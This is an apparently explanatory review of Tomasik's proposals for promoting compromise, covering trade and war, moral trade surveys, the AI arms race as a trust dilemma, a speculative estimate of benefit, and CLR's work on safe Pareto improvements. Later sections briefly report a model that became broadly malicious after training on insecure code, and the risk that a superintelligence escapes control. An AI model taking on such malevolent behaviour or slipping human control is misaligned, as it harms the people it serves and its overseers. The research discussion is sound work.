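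Trade should help by giving both sides more to lose from war, which widens the range of bargains they prefer to fighting. Tomasik thinks it also makes people care more about distant partners. He repeats the politician Jon Huntsman's example of farmers in Utah who export alfalfa to China, which for them has gone "from enemy to customer". The historian Margaret MacMillan, however, suggests that globalisation can increase hostility to outsiders and may have contributed to the First World War. Tomasik guesses that any such effect is temporary.

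In *Trade and War, Revisited*, Ito (2025) compared trade and military disputes between countries from 1976 to 2014. He reports that doubling the trade between two countries is associated with "a 0.05% decrease" in disputes. His model estimates the probability of a dispute directly, so the figure probably means 0.05 percentage points. Only 1,178 of his 267,344 observations (0.44%) involved a dispute, so this would be a reduction of roughly a tenth relative to that rate.

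The link was clearest between two democracies, weaker in other pairs and absent between two authoritarian states, so Tomasik's alfalfa farmers are not a promising case. Philippe Martin and colleagues argued in 2008 that trade with a rival makes war less likely, but that trade with everyone else makes it more likely, because each side then has less to lose by fighting the other. Ito found the same pattern when he compared trade and disputes in the same year, but it disappeared when he used trade from four years earlier, as Martin and colleagues had done. He also tried their method for separating the effect of trade on peace from the effect of peace on trade, but had to abandon it. Trade probably helps a little, but it is not a reliable restraint on two hostile autocracies.

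### Rules between states and world government

Tomasik also borrows three suggestions from Robert Keohane, a scholar of international relations:

- Make the rules clear, check that states follow them, and specify the punishment for breaking them.
- Set up lasting institutions, so that each new negotiation costs less than the last. The later rounds of the GATT trade agreements, for example, could reuse procedures from the earlier ones.
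- Assure states that they will go on dealing with each other, so that cheating now has a price later.

Institutions, openness and better knowledge should work well for tariffs, where a cheated country can retaliate the next year. They offer less protection against a surprise attack or a sudden shift in power, because the victim may never get the chance to retaliate. Inspections would still help if they gave the other side enough warning to react.

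Tomasik hopes for an eventual world government that could enforce bargains between countries. He compares it to the sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, to whom people give up some freedom in order to escape a war of all against all. But such a government would be worth fighting to control, since whoever controlled it could rewrite every bargain and nobody outside it could stop them. Many states have had long civil wars despite having governments.

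Setting up a world government would run into the same commitment problem. A powerful country that handed over its army would become much weaker at once, and would have only a promise that the new authority would respect its interests. Keohane's more modest measures avoid this because countries can adopt them gradually and keep the means to defend themselves.

### Values that people won't sell

Some disputed things seem impossible to divide. Two princes can't both sit on the same throne, and a holy site may lose its meaning if two religions split it. Fearon doubts that this causes many wars by itself, because states can usually add money or other issues to the deal. President McKinley, for example, considered buying Cuba from Spain to avoid fighting over it. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia families have done for construction contracts. Powell argues that indivisibility is actually a commitment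 problem. Both sides would do better with a lottery that had the same odds as a war, since it destroys nothing, but the loser might reject the result and fight anyway.

In *Gains from Trade*, Tomasik says that offering people money to give up a sacred value seems to make them less willing to compromise. His examples include abortion, holy lands and Iran's nuclear programme. People seem more willing to give way in return for a concession on another sacred value. A mediator would then have to find out what each side holds sacred, because no single form of compensation would work for everyone.

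*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) develops the idea of trade between people with different moral concerns. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares mostly about animals, and Paul cares mostly about global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat, and each thinks the world is better for it. Opponents can trade too. If Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity, they can both give to Oxfam instead.

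The deal can work even if both donors overrate their own side. If each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each will see the two donations as equivalent to a net $500 for their own cause. Each will then prefer $2,000 for Oxfam as long as they value a dollar to Oxfam more than 25 cents to their own campaign.

The main obstacle is trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul isn't secretly eating meat and that he wasn't about to become a vegetarian anyway. Receipts and deposits can help with the first worry, but no contract can settle the second. Ord adds that under most theories that judge actions only by their consequences, people should break the deal if nobody could enforce it or find out that they had cheated. Many suffering reducers hold such theories, so they especially need institutions that make their promises believable.

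In a 2025 draft, *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc tested whether Americans would accept such deals. He asked 2,244 people to imagine that they and a stranger were about to give $100 each to opposing causes, but could both give to a charity such as a children's hospital instead. The deal was accepted by 86.2% when the causes were the Democratic and Republican parties, and by 73% when they were the two sides of the abortion debate. In a second survey, of 2,139 partisans in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, the alternative was public parks rather than a charity they had chosen. About 83% agreed, as did 78% of those with strong views.

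In the first survey, Pelc also asked what might make people think twice:

| Main concern | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| The other person might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| My side uses donations more effectively | 12% | 14% |
| People shouldn't make deals over moral or political beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

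People most often named distrust as their concern, but on abortion they more often objected on principle. Support also fell when Pelc first told people how members of Congress trade votes, although he had expected this to make moral trade seem normal. The effect disappeared among people who judged actions mainly by their results, which suggests that the comparison reminded the others that they dislike bargaining over principles.

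No real money changed hands, so these figures are better evidence that people like the idea than that they would go through with it. Websites helped voters swap votes in the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections, but a secret ballot makes such a deal impossible to check. A site called Repledge would have solved this in 2012 by collecting opposing political donations and sending the matched amounts to charity, but it never made a trade. Pelc reports that regulators eventually approved the site but that the founder lacked the money to run it.

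It is also unclear whether a trade makes opponents like each other more. In a draft paper, Pelc found no statistically significant improvement after people heard that the other side had accepted. But according to the summary of another version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, trading may foster political tolerance. This matters less for a bargain than for moral blending, since Rebecca and Christopher can both gain without changing their minds about guns or each other.

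### Would more research help?

Tomasik thinks research on the theory of compromise could be very valuable, especially research on how to maintain agreements when a technological breakthrough disrupts the institutions that support them. Fearon's and Powell's work supports this view because it identifies which bargains are likely to fail and why, but it is less useful for forecasting. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads. Better theory might therefore reduce the number of wars even if no one could say which ones it prevented.

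Tomasik also looks for technologies that would make cooperation easier without making conflict more dangerous. A friend suggested machine translation, which could do some of what the inventor of Esperanto hoped a common language would do. Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu later found that American sellers on eBay exported more to Spanish-speaking Latin America after the site introduced machine translation. This shows that language had been a barrier to trade, but not that buyers and sellers became friendlier, since a buyer may never think about the seller's country. Translation can also spread hostility by letting people understand insults in other languages. Good machine translation is now cheap and widely available, so charities have much less reason to support it than they did in 2013.

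Last, Tomasik asks whether it would be good for more people to understand game theory, the mathematical study of how people choose when the result depends on what others do. It teaches people to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where some would have cooperated by instinct. But it also helps them see when a war or lawsuit is a mistake, and how to change the payoffs so that cooperation makes sense. He thinks the benefits probably outweigh the harm. He also thinks the knowledge will spread whatever anyone does, because people who lack it tend to lose resources to those who have it.

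One of his worries comes from experiments by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak. In a many-player prisoner's dilemma, people chose how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenters increased and shared out equally. People who had to decide quickly gave more than people who had to wait, which suggested that cooperation is intuitive and calculation makes people selfish. A large replication in many laboratories found essentially no difference when the researchers counted everyone. A difference appeared only when they left out people who had ignored the time limits, and those people may have differed from the rest in other ways. This weakens the case for keeping people away from game theory, although the experiments tested the effect of a few extra seconds of thought rather than of studying the subject.

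## Would promoting compromise reduce suffering, and what did the institute do with the idea?

Tomasik's aim is to reduce suffering, and even if some of these proposals make bargains more common, a peaceful world could still contain a great deal of suffering. He connected compromise to reducing suffering in three companion essays, which he first wrote between December 2013 and January 2014.

### The race Tomasik wanted to avoid

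In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Tomasik argued that powerful countries would not let private companies develop AGI indefinitely. Eventually the US military would take the project away from Google or Facebook, unless it was already secretly ahead of them. Governments would then race each other, and a government afraid of losing would be tempted to skimp on safety. The winner would also be less likely to build an AI that gave any weight to its enemy's values.

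In late 2026, companies still lead the work. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the pace of progress, and will use the 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, openness about risks and independent checks. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that this needs the support of the United States and China.

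Tomasik wasn't confident about arms control. He quoted Ted Greenwood's 1986 conclusion that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and could build. A friend warned him that talking about a race might start one. Tomasik thought the risk was small, since films had already made powerful AI familiar, and governments with decades of warning would be more likely to negotiate than panic. He suspected that direct research on AI safety was worth more than work on cooperation. But he thought cooperation would appeal to donors who didn't want to fund safety research.

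Slowing a race would give people more time to think before they made irreversible decisions about the galaxy. A stable society could also pass laws to protect machines that might suffer, such as simulated creatures or programs that learn from reward and punishment. Tomasik's main reason is that most future suffering may come from something nobody can yet anticipate, and people living under peaceful institutions would be better able to deal with it.

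People would also have to want to reduce suffering. Gloor notes that attitudes to animals are much better now than in medieval times, when people tortured them for public amusement, but humans harm vastly more animals than ever because farming has become more efficient. Factory farming developed in countries with stable laws and plenty of time to reflect.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Tomasik likened the race to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this is the wrong model. They consider artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The usual argument for racing is that ASI would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, its rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The country might also lose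 control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army, and the few people who did control it could overthrow their own government.

A country that understood these dangers would prefer that nobody built ASI, and would build it only because it feared someone else would. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and by defecting if the other defects.

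In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a race is worth 1 to each. If only one country holds back, it should get 0 and the other 2. (Their printed table swaps these two numbers, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the other country did.) If one country thinks the other will hold back with probability q, restraint is worth 10q to it and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q. Restraint is better whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, q would have to be above 50%. So inspections don't need to be perfect, and countries can tolerate more doubt the worse they expect a race to be.

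The result holds only if governments value mutual restraint more than winning. A government that valued sole possession of ASI at 12 would again face a prisoner's dilemma, and leaders who trust their own engineers may well value it that highly.

Fear can also start a race between governments that would both rather avoid one. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. Because it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds ASI. Inspections that lowered the estimated chance of China building one below 10% would reverse the decision.

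Inspections thorough enough to be convincing can expose military secrets, which is one reason arms-control treaties are rare. Katzke and Futerman expect ASI to be an easier case because it would need very large data centres, which a country could keep separate from its other military computing. They concede that this would change if developers could spread the training over many sites or do it with far less computing power.

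### An estimate of the benefit

Tomasik tried to put a number on the value of cooperation in *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014). He followed one scenario, in which two powers race to build AI but could be brought to compromise, and chose guesses that he considered deliberately low:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Humanity survives the next few centuries, leaving aside dangers from AI | 40% |
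| It develops strong AI in that time | 20% |
| The AI takes on human values | 5% |
| Those values last indefinitely | 5% |
| Nations compete to build the AI first | 10% |
| Enough work on cooperation turns the competition into a compromise | 10% |
| One year of one person's work, as a share of "enough" | 1 in 10 billion |
| Reduction in suffering from the compromise | 1 in 1,000 |
| The two powers' different attitudes to suffering would have lasted in their AIs | 10% |
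| Chance that the work helps, minus the chance that it harms (65% − 35%) | 0.3 |

The product, 6 × 10⁻²¹, is the fraction of all future suffering that one person would prevent by working on cooperation for a year. "Enough" work means that 1% of the world's working adults spend their careers on cooperation over a period of 200 years. Tomasik assumes that a smaller effort would have a proportionally smaller effect.

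Tomasik gets the reduction of 1 in 1,000 by supposing that one of two rival powers cares slightly more about suffering. If its victory would lead to an amount of suffering X and its rival's to 1.02X, and each is equally likely to win, the expected amount is 1.01X. He guesses that a compromise would lower this to 1.009X. Raising the more humane power's chance of winning from 50% to 55% would lower it by the same amount, so even on his numbers compromise isn't obviously better than taking sides.

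He then estimates how much suffering there is to prevent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that our part of the universe could support 10³⁸ people for 10¹⁰ years, or 10⁴⁸ years of experience. Tomasik assumes that one part in 100,000 of this would be suffering and that the chance of such a future is 10⁻⁸. He multiplies by a further 10⁻¹⁰ because it is extremely unlikely that people alive today are among the few who could influence so many lives. That leaves 10²⁵ years of suffering. Multiplying this by 6 × 10⁻²¹ gives 60,000 years of suffering prevented for each year of work, or about 150 days for each dollar if a year of work costs $150,000.

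The last discount affects the result most. If Tomasik had used 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻¹⁰, the result would have been 100,000 times as large, at 6 billion years, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle which figure is right. His 20% chance of strong AI now looks far too low, but raising it to 100% would only multiply the result by five.

Whether the estimate is positive depends on Tomasik's 65–35 odds that the work helps rather than harms. He includes these odds because well-meaning activists might, for example, upset the balance of nuclear deterrence and make war more likely. At 50–50 the benefit is zero, and at 45–55 each year of work causes 20,000 years of suffering. He gives no evidence for 65%. Calling the estimate a "lower bound" is therefore misleading, because cautious guesses about everything else make it smaller but no more likely to be positive.

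Tomasik warns readers not to compare the figure with the usual estimates of what charities achieve per dollar, because his inputs are too arbitrary and he has followed only one of many possible futures. The effects of other attempts to influence the far future would also look enormous if someone multiplied them by the same number of lives. If physics allowed infinite computation, every second of work would prevent infinite expected suffering. He doubts that promoting compromise would rank first in such a calculation, and relies more on the general idea that it is good to create gains for many value systems.

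### Could it backfire?

Tomasik's calculation leaves out the possibility that peace may make space colonisation more likely, and nearly all the suffering in his estimate would happen after colonisation. If compromise reduced the suffering in a colonised future by 1 in 1,000 but raised the chance of colonisation from 50% to anything above about 50.05%, expected suffering would go up. With a 10% reduction in suffering, the chance of colonisation could rise to 55% and compromise would still lower expected suffering.

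Tomasik proposes that suffering reducers accept space colonisation in return for safeguards against suffering. In *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), he adds that the colonisers should focus on making it more humane and better governed instead of more likely. This is probably the best deal a small movement can get, but it has the weakness that Fearon identified in other bargains. Suffering reducers would give up their opposition now, while the colonisers would do most of their part much later, when it might be impossible to hold them to it.

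More generally, opponents may take advantage of concessions. Tomasik imagines two clubs at a university fair promoting rival text editors, Emacs and Vi. An hour spent organising the fair brings each club 10 new members, while an hour spent on a club's own booth brings it 15 and its rival none. Each club thinks the other does harm, so it counts one point for each member it gains and subtracts half a point for each member its rival gains. If both help to organise, each scores 10. If both work on their booths, each scores 7.5. If only one helps, that club scores −2.5 and its rival scores 20. Each club therefore scores 10 points more by working on its own booth, whatever the other does.

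But there may be another fair next year, and a club that has been let down can stop helping. Tomasik advises helping other value systems, especially powerful ones, when this takes little sacrifice, and stopping if their supporters don't cooperate. He criticises Barack Obama for repeatedly making concessions to Republicans and getting nothing in return. He also warns that it can be hard to tell whether a government has made a real concession or would have changed its policy anyway. For small deals, checking may not be worth the effort.

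In *Why altruists should be cooperative* (2020), Magnus Vinding, who also writes about preventing suffering, cites *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* and adds a reason to compromise that Tomasik's estimate leaves out. He thinks the most worrying s-risks probably come from agents who cause suffering deliberately, and that hatred, polarisation and the desire for revenge make these risks more likely. Needlessly hostile campaigners could even turn the beings they want to protect into targets. If he is right, avoiding bitter conflict could matter much more than the small difference between two powers' attitudes to suffering. But he also accepts that altruists can be too accommodating.

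A more basic problem is that nobody may be able to say whether the odds are 65–35 or 35–65. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, listed among the 2025 work on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Sylvester Kollin and three colleagues argue that people often have no good way to assign probabilities to the distant effects of their actions. They propose setting aside the effects people are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. They conclude that this favours work with near-term benefits, which would count against promoting compromise for the sake of the far future. A drawback of their method is that it can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

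In a partial reply, Tomasik supposes that short-term work is certain to be worth 1, while long-term work has a 1/N chance of being worth a large number N and is otherwise worth nothing. Both are worth 1 on average. But people who start with long-term work and find out halfway that it is useless can switch and still get half the value of short-term work, so starting with long-term work is worth about 1.5. This assumes that they find out by then and that their earlier work did no harm, and someone who is clueless about the effects of promoting compromise can't assume either.

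### Moral trade and threats

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) doubt that people will come to share the same values, even with superintelligent advisers, which makes moral blending less promising. They are more optimistic about compromise, and think the most likely route to a nearly ideal future is for a minority who care about doing good to trade with everyone else.

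Such trades could be very large. If most people wanted a pleasant, familiar kind of utopia and a few wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. People who value bliss could also join with people who value wisdom in a society that has both. As with Tomasik's paperclips and staples, the sides gain much less from trade when each wants as many resources as possible for its own narrow purpose. Superintelligent AI might solve the problem of trust by making contracts unbreakable. Partly because of these arguments, Will MacAskill raised his estimate of how much of its potential value the future can be expected to achieve, if humanity survives, from less than 1% to 5–10%.

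Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe several possible obstacles to these trades. If only a few people hold power, there may be no one to bargain for the best values. A majority could ban things that a minority values highly. Timing matters too, because people who would settle for modest wealth today may want ever more resources once they are very rich.

They are especially worried about threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. Even a few such threats, if carried out, could cancel most of the value of the future on any view that gives bad outcomes extra weight. Suffering reducers are the obvious victims of such extortion, so more bargaining could make the world worse for them unless somebody finds a way to prevent threats or make them less harmful.

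### From FRI's mission to safe Pareto improvements

FRI never made the 2013 list its main programme. On its old mission page, it named safety mechanisms for AI as one of the most promising ways to prevent s-risks, and said that other promising options "might be found" in areas such as international cooperation. In 2020 the institute, by then called CLR, published the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. In its plans for 2021, CLR put cooperation and conflict first, including research on how AI systems bargain, and malevolence second, including how an AI might acquire the goal of creating suffering.

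By 2025 CLR had settled on two subjects, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*. One is the "personas", or characters, that language models take on. CLR researchers helped discover that a model trained only to write insecure code may also start giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. They have since worked on ways to prevent this and studied whether training an AI on games in which one player's gain is another's loss makes it spiteful. In 2026 CLR decided to concentrate on malevolent personas.

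The other subject is safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. CLR says the 2020 agenda still influences this work. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) starts from a danger created by AIs that may be able to make promises they can't break. Suppose two AIs are dividing a resource, and each can build a successor that will always demand 60%. Neither can immediately see what the other has done. Both lock in the demand, and because the total is 120%, they end up in a conflict neither wanted. An AI could promise to back down if the demands clashed, but its rival might take advantage by demanding more.

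One kind of SPI is a simulated war. Both AIs keep their 60% demands, but agree beforehand that if bargaining fails, they will simulate the war and accept the result. With the odds and costs of Fearon's $100 example, each could expect $50 from the simulation instead of $30 from a real war, and they don't have to agree on a fair division.

A second kind, the surrogate goal, deals with threats. Suppose an AI wants to prevent suffering, and a rival might threaten to create some. The AI could build a successor that still objects to suffering but objects very slightly more to anyone printing a certain meaningless number. The rival can now get the same concessions by threatening to print the number. If the successor refuses and the rival carries out the threat, nobody suffers.

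Most of the proposals on Tomasik's 2013 list try to help people reach or keep a bargain by changing their values, information or institutions. These SPIs leave each side's values and demands essentially unchanged and reduce the harm when bargaining fails. CLR also hopes to persuade a much smaller group, the technical staff at AI companies. But SPIs still depend on commitment. For example, the loser of a simulated war has to accept defeat.

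Agents may also refuse to join. If a failed bargain does less harm, each side has a reason to demand more, so DiGiovanni suggests that an agent should make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. Two agents might insist on different SPIs, which would give them something new to fight over. Developers could also rule SPIs out by accident. For example, a company might forbid its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

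DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, but thinks the stakes justify trying to make this more likely. CLR has begun testing whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs. In its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), it reported that a shortage of researchers was holding the work back, and announced a four-week online course to find more.
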